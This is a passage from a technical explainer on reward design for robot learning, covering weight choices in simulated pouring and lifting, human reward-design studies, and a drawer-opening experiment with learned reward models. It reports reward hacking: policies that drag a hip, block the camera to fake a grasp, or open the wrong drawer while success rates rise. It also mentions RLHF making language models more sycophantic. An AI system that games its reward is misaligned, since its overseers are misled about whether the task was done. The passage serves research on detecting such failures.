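Here $v$ is forward speed, $h$ is torso height, $d$ is the deviation from a level posture, and $\Delta a$ is the change in actions since the last step. $L$ is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. Like the gates in earlier sections, the product makes speed worth less when posture is bad. A robot running at exactly 2 m/s with its torso 14 cm too low and tilted by 20 degrees would earn about 9 percent of the full reward, even with smooth actions. The absolute values give the reward a sharp peak at the target speed, which avoids the flat top that let Bora's humanoid creep.

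Ma and colleagues then tried both policies on the real robot:

| Reward | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without the safety instruction | 1.83 | 0.00 |
| With the safety instruction | 1.70 | 1.21 |

In simulation, the policy trained without the instruction was faster, but it ran on three feet with its hip dragging on the ground. When it was run on the real robot, the robot fell on its face at the starting line. Varying friction, mass and other physical properties at random during training raised the average speed of the policies trained on the safer reward to 1.66 m/s. Policies trained on a reward and physics settings designed by people reached 1.32 m/s. That reward had twelve terms, and policies trained on it made little progress in simulation without a curriculum that gradually raised the speed.

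The instruction worked by changing which rewards GPT-4 proposed. The score used to choose among them measured only speed, so a faster robot that dragged its hip would still have scored higher. Much of the reward design also came from the people who wrote the instruction. They named torso height, level posture, smoothness and joint limits, and GPT-4 turned each one into a factor. Which factor mattered most is unclear, because the two rewards differ in several terms and in how they combine them.

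The safer reward would not have penalized Bora's waist position either. Its factor $L$ drops to 0 only when a joint goes beyond its limit, so a joint resting exactly at the limit still gets full credit, and no other factor depends on the positions of individual joints.

DrEureka revised its rewards using only scores and training statistics, whereas some later systems also use recordings of the robot. Sadikoglu and colleagues' method for gaits uses a video model's comments to revise the next reward. They transferred one trotting policy to a real Unitree Go2, where it stepped more regularly over seven or eight trials than the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained on a hand-written reward. The manufacturer's controller, however, kept the diagonal legs more closely in unison. They showed an advantage over rival language-model methods only in simulation, because they didn't run those methods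 on the real robot.

Video judges also have limits. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that write programs for robots, argues that trustworthy evidence about behaviour is increasingly the bottleneck. It cites a robot manipulation benchmark on which the best of 13 automatic judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

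*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) ran the same tests on six automatic reward-design methods. On HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of whom also wrote the paper, but a second piece of evidence depends less on taste. The researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned about as much reward as the nine policies. These controllers were not trained, so neither a curriculum nor a failure to learn can explain their scores, and the fault in this case lies in the reward.

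## Pouring and lifting under different reward weights

In most of the cases so far, the reward lacked a term or measured the wrong thing. A designer who has the right terms still has to choose their weights. Two sets of experiments with simulated robot arms show how much the learned policy depends on these weights, and how hard it is to predict the effect of a given weight.

### Twenty-five weightings of one pour

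Van Buuren, Giglio and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Skill Diversification via Active Mutation of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated Franka Panda arm to pour liquid from a glass into a container standing on a scale. Their reward is

$$R = e^{-t/w_t}\; w_a A \;-\; w_e E$$

where $A$ is the amount of liquid in the container, $t$ is the time spent so far and $E$ is effort, measured from the joint torques. They kept the accuracy weight $w_a$ fixed and combined five values of the time weight $w_t$ with five of the effort weight $w_e$. The values appear in the master's thesis behind the paper, van Buuren (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of PPO Cost Functions on Skill Mutation*: 1, 13, 25, 37 and 49 for time, and 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 for effort. The middle values, 25 and 0.30, are a baseline that already produced a good pour.

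The formula divides by the time weight $w_t$, so a larger $w_t$ penalizes slowness less. If $t$ is in seconds, liquid in the container after 5.5 seconds counts for 80 percent of its full value when $w_t$ is 25, but for only 0.4 percent when $w_t$ is 1. The effort penalty does not shrink with time, so lowering $w_t$ also increases that penalty relative to the reward for liquid.

For each weighting, van Buuren and colleagues trained three policies and ran each one ten times, for a total of 750 runs. They watched the results and sorted the policies by hand into those that poured, those that might be useful for some other task, and those with no identifiable use. Trials in which the robot was still pouring at the end did not count.

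A fast pour reached the target weight in about 5.5 seconds and a slow one in about 7.5. Three unrequested behaviours also appeared. In "rim cleaning", the robot poured along the edge of the container, so some of the liquid ran down the outside. In "mixing", it shook the glass as it poured, and the liquid arrived in bursts. In "watering", it swept the glass sideways, splashed liquid over a wide area and never reached the target weight.

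With the time weight at 25, the outcomes were:

| Effort weight | Outcome |
|---:|---|
| 0 | fast pour |
| 0.15 | nothing useful |
| 0.30 | baseline pour |
| 0.45 | baseline pour and shaking |
| 0.60 | nothing useful |

The next table counts the outcomes across all five time weights, using the labels on the thesis's map of results. (The text of both documents gives totals of 16, 4 and 5, but the labels add up to 15, 5 and 5.)

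| Effort weight | Poured | Only another behaviour | Nothing useful |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | 4 | 1 (watering) | 0 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 2 (mixing) | 1 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 4 | 1 (mixing) | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 (rim cleaning) | 3 |

As one would expect, all four successful pours were fast without an effort penalty, while only one of the four was fast at a penalty of 0.45, and most weightings produced nothing at 0.60. The shaking is more surprising, since the thesis lists suppressing jittery movement as one purpose of the effort term. Shaking appeared, alone or alongside pouring, under 7 of the 20 weightings with an effort penalty and 1 of the 5 without. With so few weightings, that difference could easily be chance, but the penalty clearly did not prevent shaking.

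The thesis concludes that even small changes to a reward can produce very different behaviour, although the changes it tested were not that small, since neighbouring effort weights differ by half the baseline value. The reward also has no term for spills, which helps explain the behaviour. Van Buuren and colleagues define success as avoiding spills, saving energy and finishing quickly, but a robot that spills liquid loses only the reward it would have earned for getting that liquid into the container. The thesis suggests adding a spill penalty in future work.

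Like Vargas and colleagues with their punching arm, van Buuren and colleagues treat the unplanned behaviours as discoveries, and propose keeping them as starting points for new tasks.

### Why a weight between two good ones can fail

The failure at an effort weight of 0.15 is odd, because the arm poured at both 0 and 0.30. A short argument suggests that the reward was not to blame. Fix the time weight, and let $B$ be the total reward a policy earns for liquid and $C$ its total effort, so that its return is $B - wC$ for an effort weight $w$. Let policy 1 be the best one at a low weight $w_1$ and policy 2 the best one at a higher weight $w_2$. Then

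$$B_1 - w_1 C_1 \ge B_2 - w_1 C_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad B_2 - w_2 C_2 \ge B_1 - w_2 C_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(w_2 - w_1)(C_1 - C_2) \ge 0$, so policy 1 uses at least as much effort as policy 2. The left-hand inequality then implies $B_1 \ge B_2$, so lowering the effort weight never reduces the best policy's reward for liquid.

If the pour at 0.30 was close to the best policy for that weight, the best policy at 0.15 must earn at least about as much reward for pouring. The arm failed to find it, much as Jueng's agent failed to find the goal when the pit gave a reward of +5. One likely reason, suggested by Van Buuren, is that effort penalties discourage the energetic movements that would lead a robot to discover how to pour. Chance also matters, since some weightings produced different behaviours across their three training runs.

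*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a weight can hamper learning even when the task is still worth completing. On simulated tasks from ManiSkill, two standard algorithms succeeded much less often once the target weight for the additional behaviour terms reached 0.25. A two-stage curriculum, which adds those terms only after a first stage of training, still succeeded every time at that weight, so good policies existed that the standard algorithms had failed to find. At 0.75, success fell to nearly zero even with the curriculum, and this result alone doesn't show whether learning failed or the task was no longer worth completing.

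A robot sometimes stops working after a designer raises a penalty because the penalty was introduced too early in training. The designer may wrongly conclude that the penalty is too high.

### Lifting and sliding with a Fetch arm

For a project in a Stanford reinforcement learning course, two students tested rewards on two tasks for the simulated Fetch arm, the robot that Vargas and colleagues used. The arm picks up an object and takes it to a target in one task, and slides an object across a table to a target in the other. The numbers from a course project deserve less weight than those of a larger study, but the students separately measured several things that other studies often combine.

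The students had the language model GPT-4o write a reward for each task in a single attempt, then refined the rewards as Eureka does. They also tried two additions. One penalised large or abrupt actions and signs of rough handling, such as dropping the object or slamming it on the table. The other penalised the policy for straying from a reference policy trained on a sparse reward, without changing the reward function.

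In the table, "correlation" is the correlation between an episode's total reward and whether it succeeded. "Large" is the violation rate for actions above a size limit, and "jerky" is the violation rate for abrupt changes from one action to the next.

| Task | Version | Success | Correlation | Large | Jerky |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slide | One attempt | 14% | 0.28 | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| | Refined | 64% | 0.87 | 11.9% | 14.3% |
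| | With physical penalties | 62% | 0.82 | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| | With reference policy | 58% | 0.87 | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| Pick and place | One attempt | 37% | 0.88 | 34.1% | 31.8% |
| | Refined | 52% | 0.96 | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| | With physical penalties | 3% | 0.99 | 59.2% | 0.1% |
| | With reference policy | 93% | 0.72 | 23.3% | 57.5% |

The one-attempt reward for sliding was

$$r = -d - 0.01\,\lVert a\rVert$$

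where $d$ is the object's distance from the target and $\lVert a\rVert$ is the size of the action. It has no bonus for success. An object that stops 4 cm from the target earns only 0.02 more per step than one that stops 6 cm away, and an action of size 2 costs just as much. If the success limit is 5 cm, as in the students' other reward, the line between a hit and a miss hardly shows up in the return.

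The students overstate the problem slightly when they interpret the correlation of 0.28 as misalignment, because the reward is still highest when the object is at the target. The correlation may be low because some targets are further away than others. A successful slide to a distant target can incur a larger total distance penalty than a near miss at a close one. Still, a reward that barely distinguishes success from failure is a poor guide for training, and refinement greatly improved both numbers.

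In pick and place with the physical penalties, the correlation between reward and success was 0.99, but the arm almost never succeeded. Correlation measures how well the reward separates successes from failures, so it can be high even when successes are rare. Suppose 3 episodes in 100 succeed, each success earns 50 more than a typical failure, and rewards otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then 0.99, but a robot that has never succeeded cannot learn from the extra 50 because it has never received it.

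The physical penalties probably discouraged the arm from attempting to grasp. Grasping takes contact and many small corrections, and a robot that never lifts an object can't drop it. On the sliding task, the same kind of penalty cut jerky actions by two thirds and lowered success by only two percentage points. Making that penalty ten times stronger reduced sliding success to zero. Strength also mattered for the penalty on throwing a package.

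The penalty covered both jerky and large actions. On pick and place, jerky actions nearly disappeared, but large actions rose from 15.5 to 59.2 percent. An arm that pushes hard and steadily in one direction would produce this pattern, because its commands are large but hardly change. The students describe the motion in their videos as smooth and conservative, which fits the drop in jerky actions better than the rise in large ones.

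The reference policy had the opposite effect. Success rose from 52 to 93 percent, while jerky actions more than doubled and the correlation fell to 0.72. A designer would choose this version if judging only by success, but the version that fails 97 percent of the time if judging only by jerk or correlation. Neither jerk nor correlation measures force, so a good score on either does not guarantee that a fragile object would survive.

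### How people set the weights

The weights in a reward don't show which terms matter unless the reader also knows the typical size of each quantity. *HLO-AMP* (2026) lists 11 reward terms for a humanoid that moves objects, with weights from 10 down to 0.0005. The smallest weight multiplies squared joint torques, so a torque of 100 newton metres in one joint produces a penalty of $0.0005 \times 100^2 = 5$ per step, which cancels the bonus of 5 that the robot gets for staying up.

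Designers also consider the learning process when they choose weights. In *Adaptive Undulatory Locomotion of Snake-like Robots in Dynamic Viscous Environments* (2026), forward speed has a weight of 10, while the penalties on joint speed and work have weights of 0.002 and 0.005. The penalties are small because a policy that moves slowly early in training would have learned to stay still under larger ones. *SUN* (2026) has a language model choose the weights but does not let it change the reward terms. The method divides by the sum of the weights, so weights of 1 and 2 represent the same preference as weights of 2 and 4.

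Most people find weights by trial and error. Ma and colleagues cite a survey of this practice from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). Booth's team also watched 30 people do it. The participants, mostly doctoral students, came from four American research universities and had used, researched or studied reinforcement learning in depth. Each had an hour to train an agent for a grid world adapted from Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty animal, so the study is evidence about reward designers but not about robots.

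The agent's goal is to avoid hunger over 200 steps, and, as before, it can't eat while thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, as well as a learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted set of values and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the true goal.

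When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards passed, compared with 47 percent when they were in opposite corners. The other 53 percent of participants had submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped them.

The usual mistake, made by 83 percent of participants, was to rank the four states by how good they seemed without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant assigned a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds sensible.

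A rough calculation shows why. The agent becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so drinking constantly earns about $0.9 \times 0.3 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.17$ per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away. On a lucky trip, the agent walks there without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps and walks back hungry and thirsty:

$$9 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 1 - 9 \times 1 = 3.7$$

That averages 0.13 per step over 28 steps, less than the agent gets for staying put. Food three steps away would yield 0.49 per step under the same assumptions, so a designer who tested only the easy layout could miss the problem.

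Booth and colleagues also found that, of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had "overfitted" it, meaning that an earlier attempt did much better than the submitted reward with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, one participant's discarded reward gave 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, while the submitted reward gave 1,031.

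"Overfitted" is a harsh word here, since participants had to submit one combination of reward and algorithm, not a reward that worked with other algorithms. The best reward in the reward design problem may also depend on the learning algorithm. But designers reuse rewards, as Bora did with a waist penalty from another robot, and a reward tuned to one setup may fail in the next. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

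### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

Some bad weights are easy to catch without training a policy. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. If each stretch of progress adds 1 and a crash subtracts 1, a drive with four stretches and a crash scores 3, while the parked car scores 0. Of nine published rewards for self-driving cars that allowed this comparison, seven gave the crashing drive a higher score than staying parked.

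Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some recorded episodes, the designer computes their returns under a proposed reward, and the coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

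In the example, a safe drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, a gamble with a 90 percent chance of a safe drive and a 10 percent chance of a crash, has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$. The reward ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would not. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. The return for a crash would have to be below −90 for the reward to rank the gamble below staying parked.

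Suppose that, in the earlier package example, a person prefers a push to standing still, and standing still to a throw. With no penalty for rough handling, the reward ranks the throw first, and the coefficient is −0.33. A penalty of 7 raises it to 1. A designer can add hints through potential-based shaping without changing the coefficient, provided the episodes in each pair start from the same conditions.

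Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, again in the hungry and thirsty grid world. In each comparison, participants chose which of two rewards matched an expert's ranking of 12 episodes. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent of the time with it. Their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. However, the task's own performance measure produced the "expert" ranking and also determined which choice was correct. Real human preferences are less consistent and take time to collect.

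*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with a harder task, in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of trials when the designer had seen the coefficient and in 20 percent when the designer had not. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the group without the coefficient had only five members, and the reported standard error of 0.20 implies that one member's reward nearly always worked while the rewards of the other four almost never did. The coefficient also reduced the work only slightly, as participants changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

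The coefficient depends on which episodes the person ranks. If none of them includes a throw, a reward that favours throwing can still score 1. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting varied behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. The landing study also assumed that its eight terms were sufficient to express the task. Bora's humanoid had no term for its waist on rough terrain, so two walks that differed only in the waist would have received the same reward under any weights. A coefficient that stays below 1 under all weights may therefore mean that a term is missing, though no weighted sum can reproduce some rankings even when every term is present.

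## A robot that opens the wrong drawer under a learned reward

A hand-written reward needs measurements, such as the distance from a box to its target. A simulator supplies these exactly, but a real robot has cameras, and it is hard to write a formula that converts camera images into a measurement of how far a drawer is open. Many researchers therefore use a reward model, a neural network that takes images of the robot and a written instruction and outputs a score. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm against two such models. The arm learned to open the requested drawer more often, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often, even though a model that receives the instruction might be expected to give that a low score.

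### How a reward model scores a video

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, write a reward model for robots as a function

$$R_\theta(o_{1:T};\,c) \to r_{1:T}$$

where $o_{1:T}$ are the images from an episode of $T$ steps, $c$ is the instruction, $r_{1:T}$ are the rewards for each step, and $\theta$ stands for the network's learned weights. The designer no longer picks terms and weights by hand, so what the reward responds to depends on the training data.

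Early reward models learned from people's choices between pairs of short clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. For each pair, a person picked the better clip overall without saying what made it better. Another simulated robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. Krakovna and colleagues attribute that failure to the human feedback, and add that a reward model can also go wrong by generalising poorly. Opening the wrong drawer is a failure of generalisation, since anyone watching the video can see which drawer the robot opened.

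Robometer, the main reward model in the drawer experiment, predicts for each video frame how much of the task is complete and whether the robot has succeeded. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) trained it from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, using more than a million recordings that cover 21 kinds of robot. In a successful demonstration, the progress target rises steadily, so frame $t$ of $T$ gets $t/T$. The model also learns to pick the better of two recordings, which lets it learn from failed attempts whose progress nobody has labelled. To make the score depend on the instruction, Liang and colleagues paired some recordings with instructions for other tasks and set the progress target for those pairs to 0.

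The second model, RoboReward-8B, gives a whole episode one score from 1 to 5. Most robot recordings show successes, so *RoboReward* describes how to turn them into failures by keeping the video and having a language model write an instruction that the video doesn't satisfy. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot can serve as a failed attempt to clean the pot. On the paper's benchmark, RoboReward-8B's scores were off by 0.665 points on average, the smallest error among 22 models. When a real arm trained with this model as its reward, its success rate at pulling out a drawer rose from 10 to 80 percent.

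Both training methods include mismatched instructions, but reward models were already known to make mistakes about objects. Liang and colleagues report that a smaller version of RoboReward often gave the top score when a robot picked up the wrong object. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the instruction is to put an onion in a pot. The robot leaves the onion on the table and puts an egg on the pot, and RoboReward-8B gives it 5 out of 5.

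Reward models can also miss how a robot does a task. Tian and colleagues asked a two-armed robot to put a lid on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, yet all three reward models they tested predicted rising rewards. They blame the shortage of failures in robot datasets, which arises because researchers who train robots by imitation have little reason to keep bad attempts.

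### The drawer experiment

Luo and colleagues gave the simulated arm the instruction "open the middle drawer". The upper drawer of the cabinet was already partly open. They sorted every episode into one of three outcomes, using joint positions from the simulator that the reward models did not receive:

- In a success, the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
- In a wrong-drawer failure, the task fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.
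- Every other episode is an "other failure", usually an attempt that made little progress.

The arm's policy was a diffusion policy, a network that generates a short sequence of movements by refining random noise in several steps. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2 percent of 512 test episodes and failed by opening the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of this policy with the same reinforcement learning algorithm for 5,040 episodes each. In some runs, the reward was Robometer's predicted probability of success at the last frame. In the control runs, it was true completion, the distance the middle drawer was open at the end divided by 54 mm and capped at 1.

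The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last column counts every episode in which the upper drawer opened by more than 20 mm, including those that also succeeded. The "Robometer recipe" is the reward that Liang and colleagues use for training on real robots. It combines predicted progress with a penalty for each step and ends the episode when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6.

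| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures | Upper drawer opened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The difference between Robometer and true completion is unlikely to be due to chance. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five completion runs. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results.

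The completion reward gives nothing for touching the upper drawer. Even without a penalty, this was enough to keep wrong-drawer failures near their initial level.

In the package task, the success test counted the thrown package as a success. Here the test correctly counts each wrong-drawer episode as a failure, but the success rate still goes up, so a designer who watches only that rate would think the training is working. The rate also overstates how well the robot does the task. Across all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that gain came from episodes in which the robot opened the upper drawer as well.

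*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a more obvious failure, in which a simulated robot trained on a vision-language model's scores. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never solved the task, which is clear from its success rate.

Luo and colleagues also compared the outcomes of the same test episodes before and after training, using a second starting policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Training mostly turned feeble attempts into completed movements, on either drawer. Over five Robometer runs, 302 episodes went from "other failure" to success and 189 went from "other failure" to wrong-drawer failure. Only 95 episodes moved between success and wrong-drawer failure, 45 in one direction and 50 in the other.

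The effect also appeared on a real Franka Research 3 arm in front of a matching cabinet, with policies trained only in simulation. Each row below covers 120 trials.

| Policy on the real arm | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The Robometer policies therefore opened the wrong drawer and failed more often than they succeeded. The 95 percent interval for the 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures is wide, from about 4 to 25 points. But each of the three Robometer policies had at least 9 such failures in 40 trials, and none of the three completion policies had more than 5.

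### Why the accuracy check passed

A designer would normally test a reward model on recorded episodes before training on it. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good, but it was 0.539, barely better than guessing, when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures.

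Both figures are correct, because the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda\,A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{wrong}}+n_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{all}}$ compares successes with all failures, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ compares them with wrong-drawer failures only, and $A_{\text{other}}$ with other failures only. Each $n$ is the number of failures of that kind. The formula holds exactly, because a failure picked at random is a wrong-drawer failure with probability $\lambda$. The starting policy had 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 others, so $\lambda = 0.17$. Successes outscored other failures 91.4 percent of the time, which gives

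$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$$

If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ would be 0, but the overall figure would still be 0.76. The rarer a kind of failure is in the test episodes, the less it affects the overall figure, even if training will soon make it common.

Good test accuracy had been misleading before. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated tasks on preferences between pairs of episodes. The models ranked 93 to 98 percent of new pairs correctly, but policies trained on them performed badly. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. The spoon approached from the front in nearly all the recorded episodes, and the model learned to give more reward as the signed distance between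 spoon and mouth fell. That distance keeps falling, below zero, after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot could earn more reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

*RoboReward* reports a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recorded episodes and the performance of policies trained with it, and recommends using that accuracy as a guide to policy performance. Accuracy may well predict success on the simulated tasks the paper tested. But success also rose in the drawer experiment, so a measure that predicts success would not have revealed the problem with the upper drawer. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) found in tests on a real arm that accuracy on recorded episodes only loosely predicted even success.

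Robometer recognises the type of task but not which drawer the instruction names. Luo and colleagues showed this by rescoring the same drawer videos with other instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02. With "open the top drawer", the wrong-drawer failures should have scored higher than the successful openings of the middle drawer, but they averaged 0.60 and the successes 0.75. RoboReward-8B had the same problem.

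The mismatched pairs in Robometer's training were meant to prevent this. They probably didn't help much with drawers, because two tasks drawn at random from a million recordings usually differ by much more than which of two similar objects the robot touches. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the same action on a different object in the scene.

### Why both outcomes grow

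Training often includes a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the starting policy produces episode $\tau$, and $\pi(\tau)$ the same for the new policy. The aim is then to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

The second expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and positive otherwise. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the new policy can move from the old one to increase reward.

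This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each episode's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by whatever number $Z$ makes the total 1:

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives this result for language models.

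To find how often each outcome occurs, add up the episodes that belong to it. If outcome $c$ had share $p_0(c)$ before training, its new share is

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{M_c}{M}, \qquad M_c = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\big], \qquad M = \sum_c p_0(c)\,M_c$$

Each outcome's share is multiplied by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over episodes with that outcome, and then the shares are rescaled to add up to 1. The example below uses invented scores, $\beta = 0.5$, and starting shares close to those in the drawer experiment. For simplicity, all episodes with the same outcome get the same score.

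| Outcome | Share before | Score | $e^{\text{score}/0.5}$ | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Success | 17% | 0.70 | 4.06 | 0.69 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 0.51 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 46% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more frequent, although the reward model scores every success above every wrong-drawer failure. They replace the feeble attempts, which score much lower than either. When $\beta$ is large, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average score is above the average over all episodes, here 0.35. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same kind of objective to explain how training on human preferences can make language models endorse users' false beliefs more often.

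Robometer's real scores fit this pattern. On the starting policy's episodes it averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall.

The formula describes the drawer training only approximately, because the algorithm limited the size of each update, not the total distance from the starting policy, and because reinforcement learning can create movements that the starting policy never made. Luo and colleagues chose $\beta$ to match the gain in reward that training had achieved, then compared the predicted outcomes with the measured ones. The formula seems to predict the direction of a change better than its size. For Robometer, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The measured rises over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. It did worse for a reward based on a classifier that recognised true success, predicting a 33-point gain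 in success when the real gain was 16.

### When wrong-drawer failures would shrink

In the example, at $\beta = 0.5$, wrong-drawer failures become less common if the reward model scores them below about 0.35. If it gave them 0.10 instead of 0.65, their share would fall from 14 to 9 percent. The classifier just mentioned scored real wrong-drawer failures at 0.05 on average, below its overall average of 0.12. Success rose in six training runs that used it, without an increase in wrong-drawer failures.

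Wrong-drawer failures can also become rarer when the starting policy is already good. Suppose the scores are the original ones, but the policy starts with 80 percent successes, 14 percent wrong-drawer failures and 6 percent other failures. The average score is then 0.66, slightly above the 0.65 for the wrong drawer, and the share of wrong-drawer failures falls to about 13 percent. The same reward model can therefore be harmful for a weak starting policy and nearly harmless for a competent one, so testing it once on someone else's recordings can't settle whether it is safe to train on.

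Stronger optimisation has a less predictable effect. In the example, lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises wrong-drawer failures to 33 percent, but lowering it to 0.02 reduces them to 6 percent and brings success to 94 percent. Failures fall only because every success outscores every wrong-drawer failure, and optimisation this strong heavily favours even slightly higher scores. Real scores vary from episode to episode, and the highest scores matter most under strong optimisation. Among nearly 21,000 episodes that Luo and colleagues collected with their second starting policy and its trained versions, 13 of the 16 highest Robometer scores went to wrong-drawer failures.

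The consequence showed up in a restricted version of the experiment, where the robot could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for an otherwise frozen policy. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 episodes, and successes fell from 12 to 4. A second run ended almost the same way. More thorough optimisation made the problem worse here, as one would expect when the fault is in the reward. It also made the fault easier to notice, because the success rate finally fell.

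### Predicting the failure before training

The rule about average scores needs only episodes from the starting policy, so a designer can apply it before training. The designer runs the starting policy, labels each episode by outcome, scores the episodes with the reward model, and checks whether wrong-object failures score above the episodes they could replace. This took 120 to 512 labelled episodes in Luo and colleagues' studies, compared with 5,040 episodes for one training run.

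They tested the rule on a second task, in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, either blue or nearly the same red, served as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target. Robometer scored a stack higher if the cube came from the second of the two positions. They predicted that training would favour the decoy when it stood in the higher-scoring position.

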